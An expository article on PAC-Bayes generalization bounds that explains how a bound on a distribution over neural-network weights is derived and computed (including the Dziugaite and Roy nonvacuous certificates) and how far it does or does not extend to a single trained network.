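# PAC-Bayes guarantees: what a bound on a distribution over weights says about a single neural network

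## What a generalization bound promises, and about which predictor

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how often a learned predictor will err on new data, in terms of quantities that can be computed from the data already in hand. PAC-Bayes bounds are one family of these theorems. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Bayes" refers to the prior and posterior distributions in the bounds, which often share little more than their names with the objects in Bayesian statistics. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes results in the late 1990s. The bounds drew much wider attention after *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used one to get an informative limit on error for networks with up to 2.4 million weights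 trained on only 55,000 images, a ratio at which most older bounds give nothing useful.

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a predictor that draws its weights at random from a distribution, but people nearly always train and use a single network with fixed weights.

### Risk, and how sure one can be of it

Suppose the task is to read handwritten digits. The theory starts from a data distribution $D$, which assigns a probability to every pair of an image and its correct label. $D$ is unknown, but we have a training set $S$ of $n$ labelled examples. The theory assumes that these examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one comes from $D$ and none influences another.

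A loss function scores a single prediction. The plainest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The **risk** of a network with weights $w$ is its expected loss on a fresh example from $D$,

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(w,x,y)],$$

which under the 0-1 loss is simply its error rate. The **empirical risk** $\hat L_S(w)$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples. Anyone can compute the empirical risk, and nobody can compute the risk, because it depends on $D$.

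Practitioners rarely train networks on the 0-1 loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. They train on a smoother substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss. A bound on the substitute is not yet a useful bound on the error rate, so Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, compute a separate bound for the 0-1 loss after training.

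Any limit on the risk can fail, because the training set is partly a matter of luck. Someone who collects digits might by chance end up with unusually tidy ones. Bounds therefore come with a confidence level $1-\delta$, and Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives the form that the end product takes:

$$\mathbb{P}_S\big(L(w) \le 0.12\big) \ge 0.99.$$

The number 0.12 is a **certificate**, the numerical upper limit on risk that a theorem gives for a particular predictor and dataset. The subscript $S$ means that the 99% is a probability over the draw of the training set. If many teams each collected their own data and ran the same procedure, at most about one in a hundred would get a false certificate, and that team could not tell from its data that the certificate was false. The chance that the next answer is right is a different probability, which is at least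 88% if the certificate holds.

The guarantee holds only for data drawn from $D$. It no longer applies if a network trained on scanned forms is then used to read house numbers in photographs, because the distribution has changed.

### Why a low training error is not enough

For a predictor that someone fixed before seeing the data, one can nearly read the risk off the training error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

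$$L(w) \le \hat L_S(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 55{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the extra term is about 0.65 percentage points. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99%, with $\delta = 0.0001$, increases it only to about 0.92.

But training uses $S$ to pick $w$. It searches a very large set of candidates for one that scores well on exactly these examples, so a good score on them is no longer independent evidence. A lookup table is the extreme case. It stores every training image with its label and guesses on all other images, so with ten digits its empirical risk is 0 but its risk is about 90%.

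Real networks can memorize their training data, much like lookup tables. Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones and found that ordinary networks still fitted the training set perfectly. Dziugaite and Roy ran a version of this experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training a network with one hidden layer of 600 units to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. With the true labels, it reached a training error of 0.1% and a test error of 1.8%. With random labels, the training error was 0.7% and the test error was 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The architecture was the same and the training errors differed by only 0.6 points, so any bound that depends only on architecture and training error has to allow a test error near 50%,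 even for the network trained on the true labels.

One can try to account for the search by making the inequality hold for every candidate at once. With $M$ candidates, $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(M/\delta)$. This increase is acceptable for a thousand candidates, but Dziugaite and Roy's network has about 471,000 weights, which at 32 bits each allow some $2^{15{,}000{,}000}$ settings. The formula then gives an upper limit on the error of roughly 970%.

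An error limit of 970% is true but useless, and is called vacuous. A certificate is **nonvacuous** when it lies below the trivial value. That value can be 100% error, which no predictor can exceed, or, more strictly, the error of random guessing, which is 50% for two balanced classes and 90% for ten. For language models, which predict the next piece of text, the loss is measured in bits and the baseline is again a random guess. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives that baseline as 15.62 bits for the small language model GPT-2 Small. The certificate was 20.11 bits with 32,000 calibration samples, which is vacuous, and 14.84 bits with 200,000, which is nonvacuous.

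That second figure clears the threshold for a nonvacuous bound by less than one bit. A nonvacuous bound rules out some error rates, but it can still be far from the true error. For their network trained on true labels, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound of 16.1%, while the error it bounds was around 3% on held-out images. With random labels the bound was 135%, which is vacuous, as it should be, so this bound separates the two cases that training error could not.

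The 16.1% bounds the average error of networks drawn from a distribution around the trained network, not the error of the trained network itself.

### A cloud of networks

Suppose a network has only two weights, and training sets them to 2.0 and −1.0, so the trained network is one point in the plane. The first weight can change by half a unit without raising the training error much, while the second can change by only a few hundredths. Points sampled from a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second, form a long, thin cloud that is densest at its centre. Every point in the cloud is a complete network with its own predictions.

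The cloud for a real network works the same way but has more axes. Each weight has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and drawing a network from the cloud means adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to each $\mu_i$. Dziugaite and Roy started from the weights found by ordinary training, then adjusted the means and standard deviations to make the bound as low as they could.

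In PAC-Bayes, the **posterior** $Q$ is any distribution over weights chosen after seeing the data. It need not come from Bayes' rule. The **prior** $P$ is a distribution fixed without looking at the data used to compute the bound. The theorem bounds the average risk of networks drawn from $Q$ by their average empirical risk plus a term that grows with the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If the prior gives no probability to individual weight settings, concentrating the posterior on a single network makes this divergence infinite, and the bound with it (*PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, 2010).

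The average empirical risk of a cloud has to be estimated, since nobody can run every network in it. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks and added a small allowance for the sampling error. Their certificates can therefore fail because of an unrepresentative training set or unrepresentative draws of weights. They allowed a probability of 2.5% for the first and 1% for the second, so the certificates hold with probability 96.5%.

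### Five predictors

To classify an input with a distribution over weights, one must first choose how to use the distribution. For example, 70% of the networks drawn from it might classify a blurry image as a 3 and the other 30% as an 8.

| Predictor | How it answers a query | What happens with the blurry image |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs predictor | Draws fresh weights from the cloud, uses them for this one query and discards them | Answers 3 about seven times in ten, and may change its answer when the same image comes back |
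| Averaged predictor | Combines the outputs of all the networks in the cloud, by averaging or by majority vote | Always 3, under a majority vote |
| One network drawn once and kept | Uses the weights from a single draw for every query | Always the same answer; before the draw, the chance that it would be 3 was 70% |
| Mean network | Uses the weights at the centre of the cloud | Always the same answer, which the 70/30 split does not determine |
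| Trained network | Uses the weights that training produced | Always the same answer, which the split does not determine either |

A standard PAC-Bayes bound applies to the Gibbs predictor, whose risk is the average $L(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[L(w)]$. Extending the guarantee to a fixed predictor requires a further argument, called **derandomization**.

The averaged predictor averages the outputs of many networks, while the mean network is a single network that uses the average of their weights. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by $w_1 w_2$. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, so the average of their outputs is also the input. The average of their weights is (0, 0), which gives a network that returns zero for every input. The difference is usually smaller for a tight Gaussian distribution, but the example shows that the mean network can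 behave differently from every network whose weights were averaged.

The mean network can also differ from the trained network, because adjusting the distribution over weights to lower the bound moves its mean. Dziugaite and Roy found that with true labels the trained weights stayed near the mean, relative to the width of the distribution, but with random labels the mean shifted considerably.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured three of the five predictors on the ten-digit version of MNIST. For a fully connected network, with a prior centred on the random initial weights, their certificate for the Gibbs predictor was 31.55%. The Gibbs predictor's error on the test images was 9.21%, the highest of the three. A majority vote of 100 sampled networks had an error of 5.72%, and the mean network had an error of 5.58%.

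The theorem does not imply that the limit also covers the other two predictors, even though they did better. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues observed that ordering on 10,000 test images. If one is willing to rely on those images, Hoeffding's inequality already limits the risk of the mean network to about 7.1% with 99% confidence, which is far tighter than 31.55%. The inequality applies because the test images played no part in choosing the weights. The advantage of a PAC-Bayes certificate is that it needs no separate test set.

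### From the certificate to the network in use

The Gibbs predictor is acceptable for some purposes but not for others. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of a breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer and a verdict that changes from one run to the next would erode trust. Does a guarantee for the distribution over weights also hold for the single network in use?

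The Gibbs predictor's risk is an average, so it does not determine the risk of any single network in the cloud. If the average is exactly 5%, every network might have a risk of 5%, or 95 in every 100 might have a risk of 2% and the other five a risk of 62%. Someone who draws one network and keeps it can at least say that bad draws are rare. A **disintegrated bound** makes this kind of statement precise by holding, with high probability over the draw, for the one network drawn. The trained network, however, was not drawn from the cloud, because an optimizer set its weights. One may well expect it to be better than its neighbours, and in the experiments above it was, with a test error of 1.8% against 3.4% for the Gibbs predictor around it. But these bounds do not prove that it will be.

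Even a perfect answer to that question would leave open whether a guarantee on average error implies anything about a given query, or about a network's goals. Risk is also an average over inputs. A network with a risk of 1% may err at random on one image in a hundred, or on every image in a particular style of handwriting that makes up 1% of the data. The certificate doesn't help someone who writes in that style. That person would want a **per-query guarantee**, a limit on the probability of failure at one given input.

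A bound on risk gives even less information about a network's goals. People use "goals" to mean, roughly, what the network steers towards across situations, including ones absent from the training data. Risk depends only on the network's outputs on inputs from $D$, as scored by one chosen loss. Two networks that give the same outputs on all of those inputs have the same risk, even if one would do something very different on an input to which $D$ assigns no probability.

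## How a PAC-Bayes bound is derived and why it needs a distribution

The theorem behind certificates such as Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% has a one-page proof, but it took about a decade to reach its present form. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson published the first result of this kind in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997). McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998) contains one bound for a countable list of predictors and another for a prior restricted to a subset of predictors. His *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) extended the guarantee to arbitrary posteriors. Matthias Seeger published a tighter version, the kl form, in 2002 while studying Gaussian processes. Maurer halved one of its terms in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), and in 2007 Olivier Catoni published a version without that term, but with a parameter the user has to set.

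In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, McAllester (2003) described the aim of PAC-Bayes as letting people put domain knowledge into a prior, as Bayesians do, while still proving a guarantee that holds whether or not the prior is good.

### Two forms of the theorem

Fix a prior $P$, a confidence level $1-\delta$ and a loss with values between 0 and 1, such as the 0-1 loss. Write $\hat L_S(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat L_S(w)]$ for the average empirical risk of networks drawn from the posterior $Q$, and $L(Q)$ for their average risk, as before. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities,

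$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right].$$

The square-root form, as Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state it, is the easier one to read. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$L(Q)\le \hat L_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The kl form has nearly the same ingredients, but it measures the gap between the two risks differently. For two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$, define

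$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\,\big[\ln q-\ln p\big]+(1-q)\,\big[\ln(1-q)-\ln(1-p)\big].$$

This is the KL divergence between the coins. It is zero when $p=q$ and grows as $p$ moves away from $q$. The theorem is then that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The kl form is also called the Langford-Seeger-Maurer bound, for instance in *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023). Its certificate has no closed-form formula, but a computer can easily find it by raising $p$ from $\hat L_S(Q)$ until $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(Q)\|p)$ reaches the right-hand side. The square-root form follows from the kl form by Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge 2(p-q)^2$, so its certificate is never lower than the kl form's.

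### A worked example

Take $n=60{,}000$ training examples and $\delta=0.05$. Suppose the networks in the cloud have an average training error of 1%, and the posterior lies 5,000 nats from the prior. The numerator is then

$$5{,}000+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{60{,}000}}{0.05}\approx 5{,}000+9.2,$$

and dividing by $n$ gives 0.0835. The kl form gives a certificate of 11.2%, because $\mathrm{kl}(0.01\|0.112)\approx 0.0835$. The square-root form gives $0.01+\sqrt{0.0835/2}\approx 21.4\%$.

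Almost all of this comes from the KL term. Of the other 9.2 nats, about 3 come from the confidence level and 6.2 from $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. Lowering the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million adds less than 11 nats to the numerator, and the certificate is still 11.2%. Doubling the KL to 10,000 nats raises the certificate to 18.8%.

How much the choice of form matters depends on the training error. With everything else as above, the certificates are:

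| Average training error | kl form | Square-root form |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| 1% | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| 10% | 26.3% | 30.4% |
| 40% | 60.3% | 60.4% |

The number of heads varies much less for a coin that almost never lands heads than for a fair coin. The kl form takes this into account, while the square-root form treats every error rate as if it were near 50%. The difference is largest for networks that fit their training data well, which are at the top of the table.

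Catoni's version, as Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, restate it, is

$$L(Q)\le\frac{1}{1-e^{-\beta}}\left[1-\exp\left(-\beta\hat L_S(Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right)\right].$$

This bound has no $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term, but it requires choosing $\beta>0$ before seeing the data. In the example, $\beta=2.5$ gives 11.2%, as good as the kl form, while $\beta=1$ gives 14.1% and $\beta=5$ gives 12.6%.

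### The derivation

The proof of the kl form starts with one network $w$ that someone fixed before seeing the data. Under the 0-1 loss, the number of training errors $k$ follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and success probability $p=L(w)$. The quantity $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w))}$ measures how misleading the training set is about this network. It equals 1 when the training error matches the risk and becomes enormous when they are far apart. Its expected value over training sets is

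$$\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\left(\frac{k/n}{p}\right)^k\left(\frac{1-k/n}{1-p}\right)^{n-k}=\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk\left(\frac kn\right)^k\left(1-\frac kn\right)^{n-k}.$$

The unknown risk $p$ cancels, so the theorem requires no knowledge of the data distribution. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) contains this calculation. Each of the $n+1$ terms on the right is the probability that a coin with bias $k/n$ gives exactly $k$ heads in $n$ throws, so the sum is at most $n+1$. Maurer used Stirling's formula to show that the sum is at most $2\sqrt n$ for $n\ge 8$. He also handled losses between 0 and 1 by showing that replacing each loss with a coin flip of the same mean can only increase the expectation.

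Since the inequality holds for each fixed network, it also holds on average over networks drawn from the prior. We can then swap the two averages and get

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w))}\right]\le 2\sqrt n.$$

The swap requires a prior that does not depend on $S$. Otherwise the prior could concentrate on networks that happen to do well on this training set, and the calculation for a network fixed in advance would not apply to them.

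Markov's inequality comes next. A nonnegative random quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of $1/\delta$ or more with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training set we actually have satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w))}\right]\le\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta},$$

which is about 9,800 in the example. The posterior has not appeared yet. The rest of the proof involves no further chance events over the training set, so its conclusion holds for all posteriors at once. An optimizer can therefore try a million posteriors and keep the one with the best bound, without the $\ln M$ penalty that one pays for a search over $M$ candidates. The KL term is the price instead.

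To bring in the posterior, the proof uses a change of measure. For any function $\phi$ of the weights whose exponential has a finite average under the prior,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\phi(w)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{\phi(w)}\right].$$

This usually carries the names of Donsker and Varadhan, although Alquier credits the finite case to Kullback and *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* traces the formula back to Gibbs in 1902. The proof is short. Define a new distribution $P_\phi$ by multiplying the density of $P$ by $e^{\phi(w)}$ and rescaling it to sum to one. Writing out the definitions gives

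$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\phi)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\phi(w)]+\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{\phi(w)}\right],$$

and the left side cannot be negative. Now set $\phi(w)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w))$, use the result from Markov's inequality and divide by $n$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w)\big)\right]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

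Finally, kl is a convex function of its two arguments taken together. Jensen's inequality for convex functions then gives

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(Q)\|L(Q)\big)\le\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w)\big)\right],$$

and combining the last two lines proves the theorem. The same argument works for other convex ways of comparing training error with risk, and *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) proves a generic theorem of which the kl form is one case.

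Maurer considered Markov's inequality the proof's loosest step. He also showed that the expectation in the first step is at least $\sqrt n$ under the 0-1 loss (for networks whose risk is neither 0 nor 1), so sharpening that step cannot remove the $\ln\sqrt n$ term. But for a network with a large KL, removing this term would tighten the bound very little, because it is only a few nats in a numerator of thousands.

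### What the theorem implies about the networks in the cloud

Applying Jensen's inequality loses information about individual networks. The line before it contains the discrepancy between each network's training error and its risk, averaged over the distribution. The theorem keeps only the discrepancy between the average training error and the average risk. Suppose half the networks in the distribution have a training error of 1% and a risk of 21%, and the other half have a training error of 21% and a risk of 1%. Every network's training error differs from its risk by 20 percentage points, but both averages are 11%, so the left side of the theorem is zero.

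The bound still limits how much of the posterior's mass bad networks can carry, because Markov's inequality applies to draws of weights as well as to draws of training sets. If the Gibbs risk is below 5%, networks with an error of 50% or more carry less than 10% of the mass, since otherwise they alone would contribute at least 5 points to the average. With the 11.2% certificate in the example, they could carry up to about 22%.

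The inequality that holds before applying Jensen's gives a tighter limit on the share of high-risk networks. Suppose every network in the example's cloud has a training error of exactly 1%. Any of these networks with a risk of at least 50% has a discrepancy of at least $\mathrm{kl}(0.01\|0.5)\approx 0.637$. The average discrepancy is at most 0.0835, so such networks make up at most about 13% of the cloud's probability mass.

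Neither limit shows which networks are bad. Under a Gaussian posterior, every single setting of the weights has probability zero, including the mean, so the theorem allows the mean network to be bad however small the share of bad networks is. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, identify the extra term that a bound on the mean network has to include.

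### Why the posterior cannot be a single network

The theorem allows the posterior to be a point mass, which puts all its probability on the trained network. This would avoid the problem, since the Gibbs predictor would then be the trained network, but with a continuous prior the KL divergence is infinite.

It helps to look first at a posterior that is simply the prior restricted to some region $U$ of weight space. Inside $U$ the ratio of the densities is $1/P(U)$ everywhere, so

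$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}.$$

A KL of 5,000 nats means that a network drawn from the prior lands in $U$ with probability $e^{-5{,}000}$, or about $10^{-2171}$, so the bound can tolerate regions that are extremely rare under the prior. But as a region shrinks to a single point, its prior probability goes to zero and the KL grows without limit. Maurer accordingly defines the divergence as infinite whenever the posterior gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under the prior.

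Gaussians show how fast the cost grows. Let the prior for weight $i$ have mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and let the posterior have mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, with all the weights independent. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{(\mu_i-m_i)^2}{\tau^2}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\tau^2}-1+\ln\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the cost of moving the mean, and the rest is the cost of changing the width. Moving a weight by one prior standard deviation costs half a nat, which is modest. For the width, suppose the network has a million weights and the posterior is a thousand times narrower than the prior in every direction. Even if no mean has moved at all, the width costs

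$$\frac{10^6}{2}\left[10^{-6}-1+\ln 10^6\right]\approx 6.4\text{ million nats}.$$

With 60,000 examples, that is 107 nats per example, and the square-root form of the bound on the error exceeds 700%. Each further tenfold narrowing adds 2.3 million nats, so the total goes to infinity as the width goes to zero.

The same formula shows why a bound for a million weights can still be useful. Narrowing one weight's distribution to a thousandth of its prior width adds about 6.4 nats to the KL divergence, while leaving it equal to the prior adds nothing. A KL divergence of 5,000 nats therefore allows about 780 weights to be narrowed this much, as long as the other 999,220 can keep their full prior width without hurting the predictions. In real networks, tolerance for noise varies gradually across weights, and the nonvacuous bounds for deep networks depend on finding posteriors that are wide wherever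 the training error allows it.

Computers store weights with finite precision, so a point mass on a real network has a finite KL under a suitable prior. But if that prior is uniform over all 32-bit settings, the KL is the same $\ln M$ penalty that led to the 970% error bound for Dziugaite and Roy's network.

### The exception: a countable list of networks

A prior that gives some networks positive probability does permit a point mass on any of them. If $h$ is such a network, then it counts as a region of its own in the formula above, and the cost of concentrating on it is $\ln(1/P(h))$. A classical result for this case, which people call the **Occam bound**, needs no posterior at all. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ on the list satisfies

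$$L(h)\le\hat L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

McAllester included this inequality in his 1998 paper, where it follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The proof gives each candidate $h$ a share $\delta P(h)$ of the failure probability $\delta$, rather than an equal share. These shares sum to at most $\delta$, however many candidates there are, because the prior's probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\delta P(h)$ for $\delta$ in Hoeffding's inequality gives the formula above. If the prior is uniform over $M$ networks, $\ln(1/P(h))$ becomes $\ln M$, the usual term for a search over $M$ candidates.

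The Occam bound covers one fixed network with no randomness in its predictions. It is useful only if the network had a high prior probability, which here means that it has a short description. A network that takes $b$ bits to describe, in a code chosen before seeing the data, can be given prior probability $2^{-b}$, which makes its complexity term $b\ln 2$ nats. The 5,000 nats of the worked example correspond to about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, whereas a million weights at 32 bits take up 4 megabytes. The bound is therefore useful for a large network only if the weights are drastically compressed.

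Even where a point mass is possible, a spread-out posterior can have a smaller KL divergence from the prior, as McAllester pointed out in 2003. Suppose a list contains $e^{1{,}000}$ networks that all have a training error of 1% and a prior probability of $e^{-6{,}000}$ each. A point mass on one of them has a KL divergence of 6,000 nats. A uniform posterior over all of them has a KL divergence of only 5,000 nats, because their combined prior probability is $e^{-5{,}000}$. In the kl form with the numbers from before, this lowers the certificate from 12.8% to 11.2%. The divergence is smaller because the posterior doesn't specify which of the equally good networks to use, so the lower certificate applies to a random choice among them and not to any particular one.

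### How this posterior differs from a Bayesian one

In Bayesian statistics, the prior, the data and a model of how the data arise determine the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each $w$ by the likelihood, the probability that the model with weights $w$ gives to the observed labels, and rescales the result. PAC-Bayes instead lets us choose the posterior freely.

In Bayesian inference, a badly wrong prior can produce badly wrong posterior probabilities. In PAC-Bayes, a bad prior leads to a large KL term and a useless bound, but the bound still holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ because the proof doesn't assume that the prior is right.

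The connection appears when one asks which posterior gives the lowest bound. In Catoni's version with $n$, $\delta$ and $\beta$ fixed, minimizing the bound means minimizing $\beta n\hat L_S(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. The change-of-measure formula identifies the minimizer at once, since it holds with equality for the distribution $P_\phi$. Here that gives the **Gibbs posterior**

$$Q^*(w)\propto P(w)\,e^{-\beta n\hat L_S(w)},$$

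which keeps the prior's shape but downweights each network exponentially in the number of training errors it makes. McAllester showed that, at least for a finite set of predictors, the posterior that minimizes the square-root bound also has this form.

Germain and colleagues then chose the loss to be the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p(y|x,w)$, which for a classifier is the cross-entropy loss. Summing it over the training set and exponentiating the negative of the sum gives the likelihood of the labels. If this loss always lies in an interval $[a,b]$, one can rescale it to $[0,1]$ and set $\beta=b-a$, which cancels the rescaling and makes the Gibbs posterior exactly the Bayesian posterior. At this optimum, the quantity that the bound penalizes, $n\hat L_S(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ in the original loss, equals $-\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior as a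 whole gave to the observed labels. Bayesians use $Z$ to compare models. So among models with the same loss range and the same amount of data, a higher marginal likelihood means a lower PAC-Bayes bound.

This match is exact only for that loss and that value of $\beta$. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) notes that the KL appears under a square root in the square-root bound but directly in the log marginal likelihood, so the two can trade fit against complexity differently.

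Setting $\beta=b-a$ can also give a loose bound. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 5 nats, so every network in the prior gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.7%, and the average training loss is 0.1 nats. Even with the KL and confidence terms set to zero, Catoni's formula gives a bound of 0.48 nats, which more data cannot lower. Germain and colleagues note a similar problem in a related bound, where the setting that yields the Bayesian posterior leaves a constant of $\frac12(b-a)^2$ that does not shrink with more data. Their alternative replaces $n$ with $\sqrt n$ in the exponent of the posterior, and the bound then converges as data accumulate. But with 60,000 examples, the optimal posterior weights the evidence as if there were only about 245, so it is much more spread out than the Bayesian posterior.

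For a deep network, it is usually too hard to sample exactly from the Gibbs posterior or to compute its KL divergence from the prior. Alquier describes the usual workaround, which is to minimize the same bound over a simpler family of distributions, such as Gaussians. The theorem still covers the result because it holds for every posterior. The only drawback is that the simpler family may not contain the posterior with the lowest bound.

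## Bounds that say something for deep networks with random weights

The theorem holds for every posterior, so getting a useful certificate for a deep network requires finding a posterior wide enough to keep the KL divergence low and narrow enough that the sampled networks still classify well. In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana found such posteriors for networks with two hidden units. They trained one network, built a distribution around it and bounded the error of the distribution rather than that of the original network, hence the "(Not)" in the title.

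To build it, they searched, one weight at a time, for the level of Gaussian noise that lowered training accuracy by a fixed amount, 5% in one experiment and 1% in another. Noise on all the weights at once does more damage, so they then shrank all the variances by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy matched that amount. They tried this on a synthetic problem with 100 training examples and on 200 records from ADULT, a standard dataset of census records. Both certificates were nonvacuous and two to three orders of magnitude below the best bound they could find for a single network. The noise also raised the error less on new data than on the training data. On ADULT, training error rose by 1 point and test error by about half a point.

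This method doesn't scale to networks with far more weights than they need. In such a network, almost any single weight can take a lot of noise without affecting the error, so testing weights one at a time gives little idea of which ones matter. Dziugaite and Roy instead ran gradient descent on the bound to set all the noise levels together.

### How to compute a certificate

Their network with a single hidden layer of 600 units, the one with the 16.1% certificate, shows each step.

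They chose a Gaussian prior with the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight, centred on the random weights from which training had started. Centring it at zero led to much worse bounds, because the hidden units of a network can be reordered without changing the function it computes. A prior centred at zero gives all these orderings equal density, while the posterior is concentrated around only one of them, so part of the KL divergence comes from specifying an ordering that makes no difference. Training probably keeps the ordering implied by the initial weights, so a prior centred there avoids much of this extra divergence. This prior is valid because the initial weights don't depend on the data.

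The variance $\lambda$ was harder to fix in advance. Dziugaite and Roy allowed a grid of values and gave each one a share of the failure probability, as in the Occam bound. This let them pick the best value after training, and it added roughly a dozen nats to the bound's complexity term.

They then trained the posterior's means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ to minimize the square-root form of the bound, with a smooth loss in place of the 0-1 loss:

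$$\tilde L_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\text{a few nats}}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Here $\tilde L_S(Q)$ is the average logistic loss of networks drawn from $Q$, scaled so that it is never below their error rate. This average can't be computed exactly, so at each step they drew one vector $\xi$ of standard Gaussian noise, formed the network with weights $\mu_i+\sigma_i\xi_i$, and used backpropagation to compute the gradient of its loss with respect to each $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. This gradient is noisy but correct on average. They preferred the square-root form to the tighter kl form at this stage because it still has a useful slope where the bound exceeds 100%.

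Over 200,000 steps, the optimization widened the distribution, which lowered the KL divergence to 5,144 nats and raised the average training error from 0.1% to about 2.8%.

The smooth loss and the square root have no further role after training. For the certificate, Dziugaite and Roy counted the actual errors of their 150,000 sampled networks. The allowance for sampling error comes from a second kl bound: with probability at least $1-\delta'$, the measured average error $\hat q$ and the true average training error $q$ satisfy

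$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat q\,\|\,q)\le\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of sampled networks. With $m=150{,}000$ and $\delta'=0.01$, the allowance is a little over a tenth of a percentage point at an error near 2.8%. It is cheap in terms of the bound but not in computing time, since 150,000 networks and 55,000 images make about eight billion predictions.

The last step is to invert the kl. The KL divergence plus the terms for confidence and for choosing $\lambda$ comes to about 5,170 nats, or 0.094 per example. The certificate is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\|p)$ is at most 0.094, which is 16.1%. The square-root form would have given 24.5%.

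The certificate is almost five times the Gibbs predictor's test error of 3.4%, and the KL term accounts for nearly all of the gap. If the KL divergence were zero and the training error unchanged, the certificate would also be about 3.4%.

Dziugaite and Roy repeated the procedure for five other architectures. The largest, with two layers of 1,200 units, had five times as many weights, but its KL divergence was only 8,558 nats and its certificate was 22.3%. So the KL divergence grows with the size of the network, but far more slowly than the number of weights.

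A poor certificate can mean that the optimizer missed a better posterior. In the random-label run, the KL divergence was 201,131 nats and the certificate was vacuous. Using the prior itself as the posterior would have given a KL divergence of zero, an error of about 50%, and a certificate of about 52%, but gradient descent did not get there from the trained weights.

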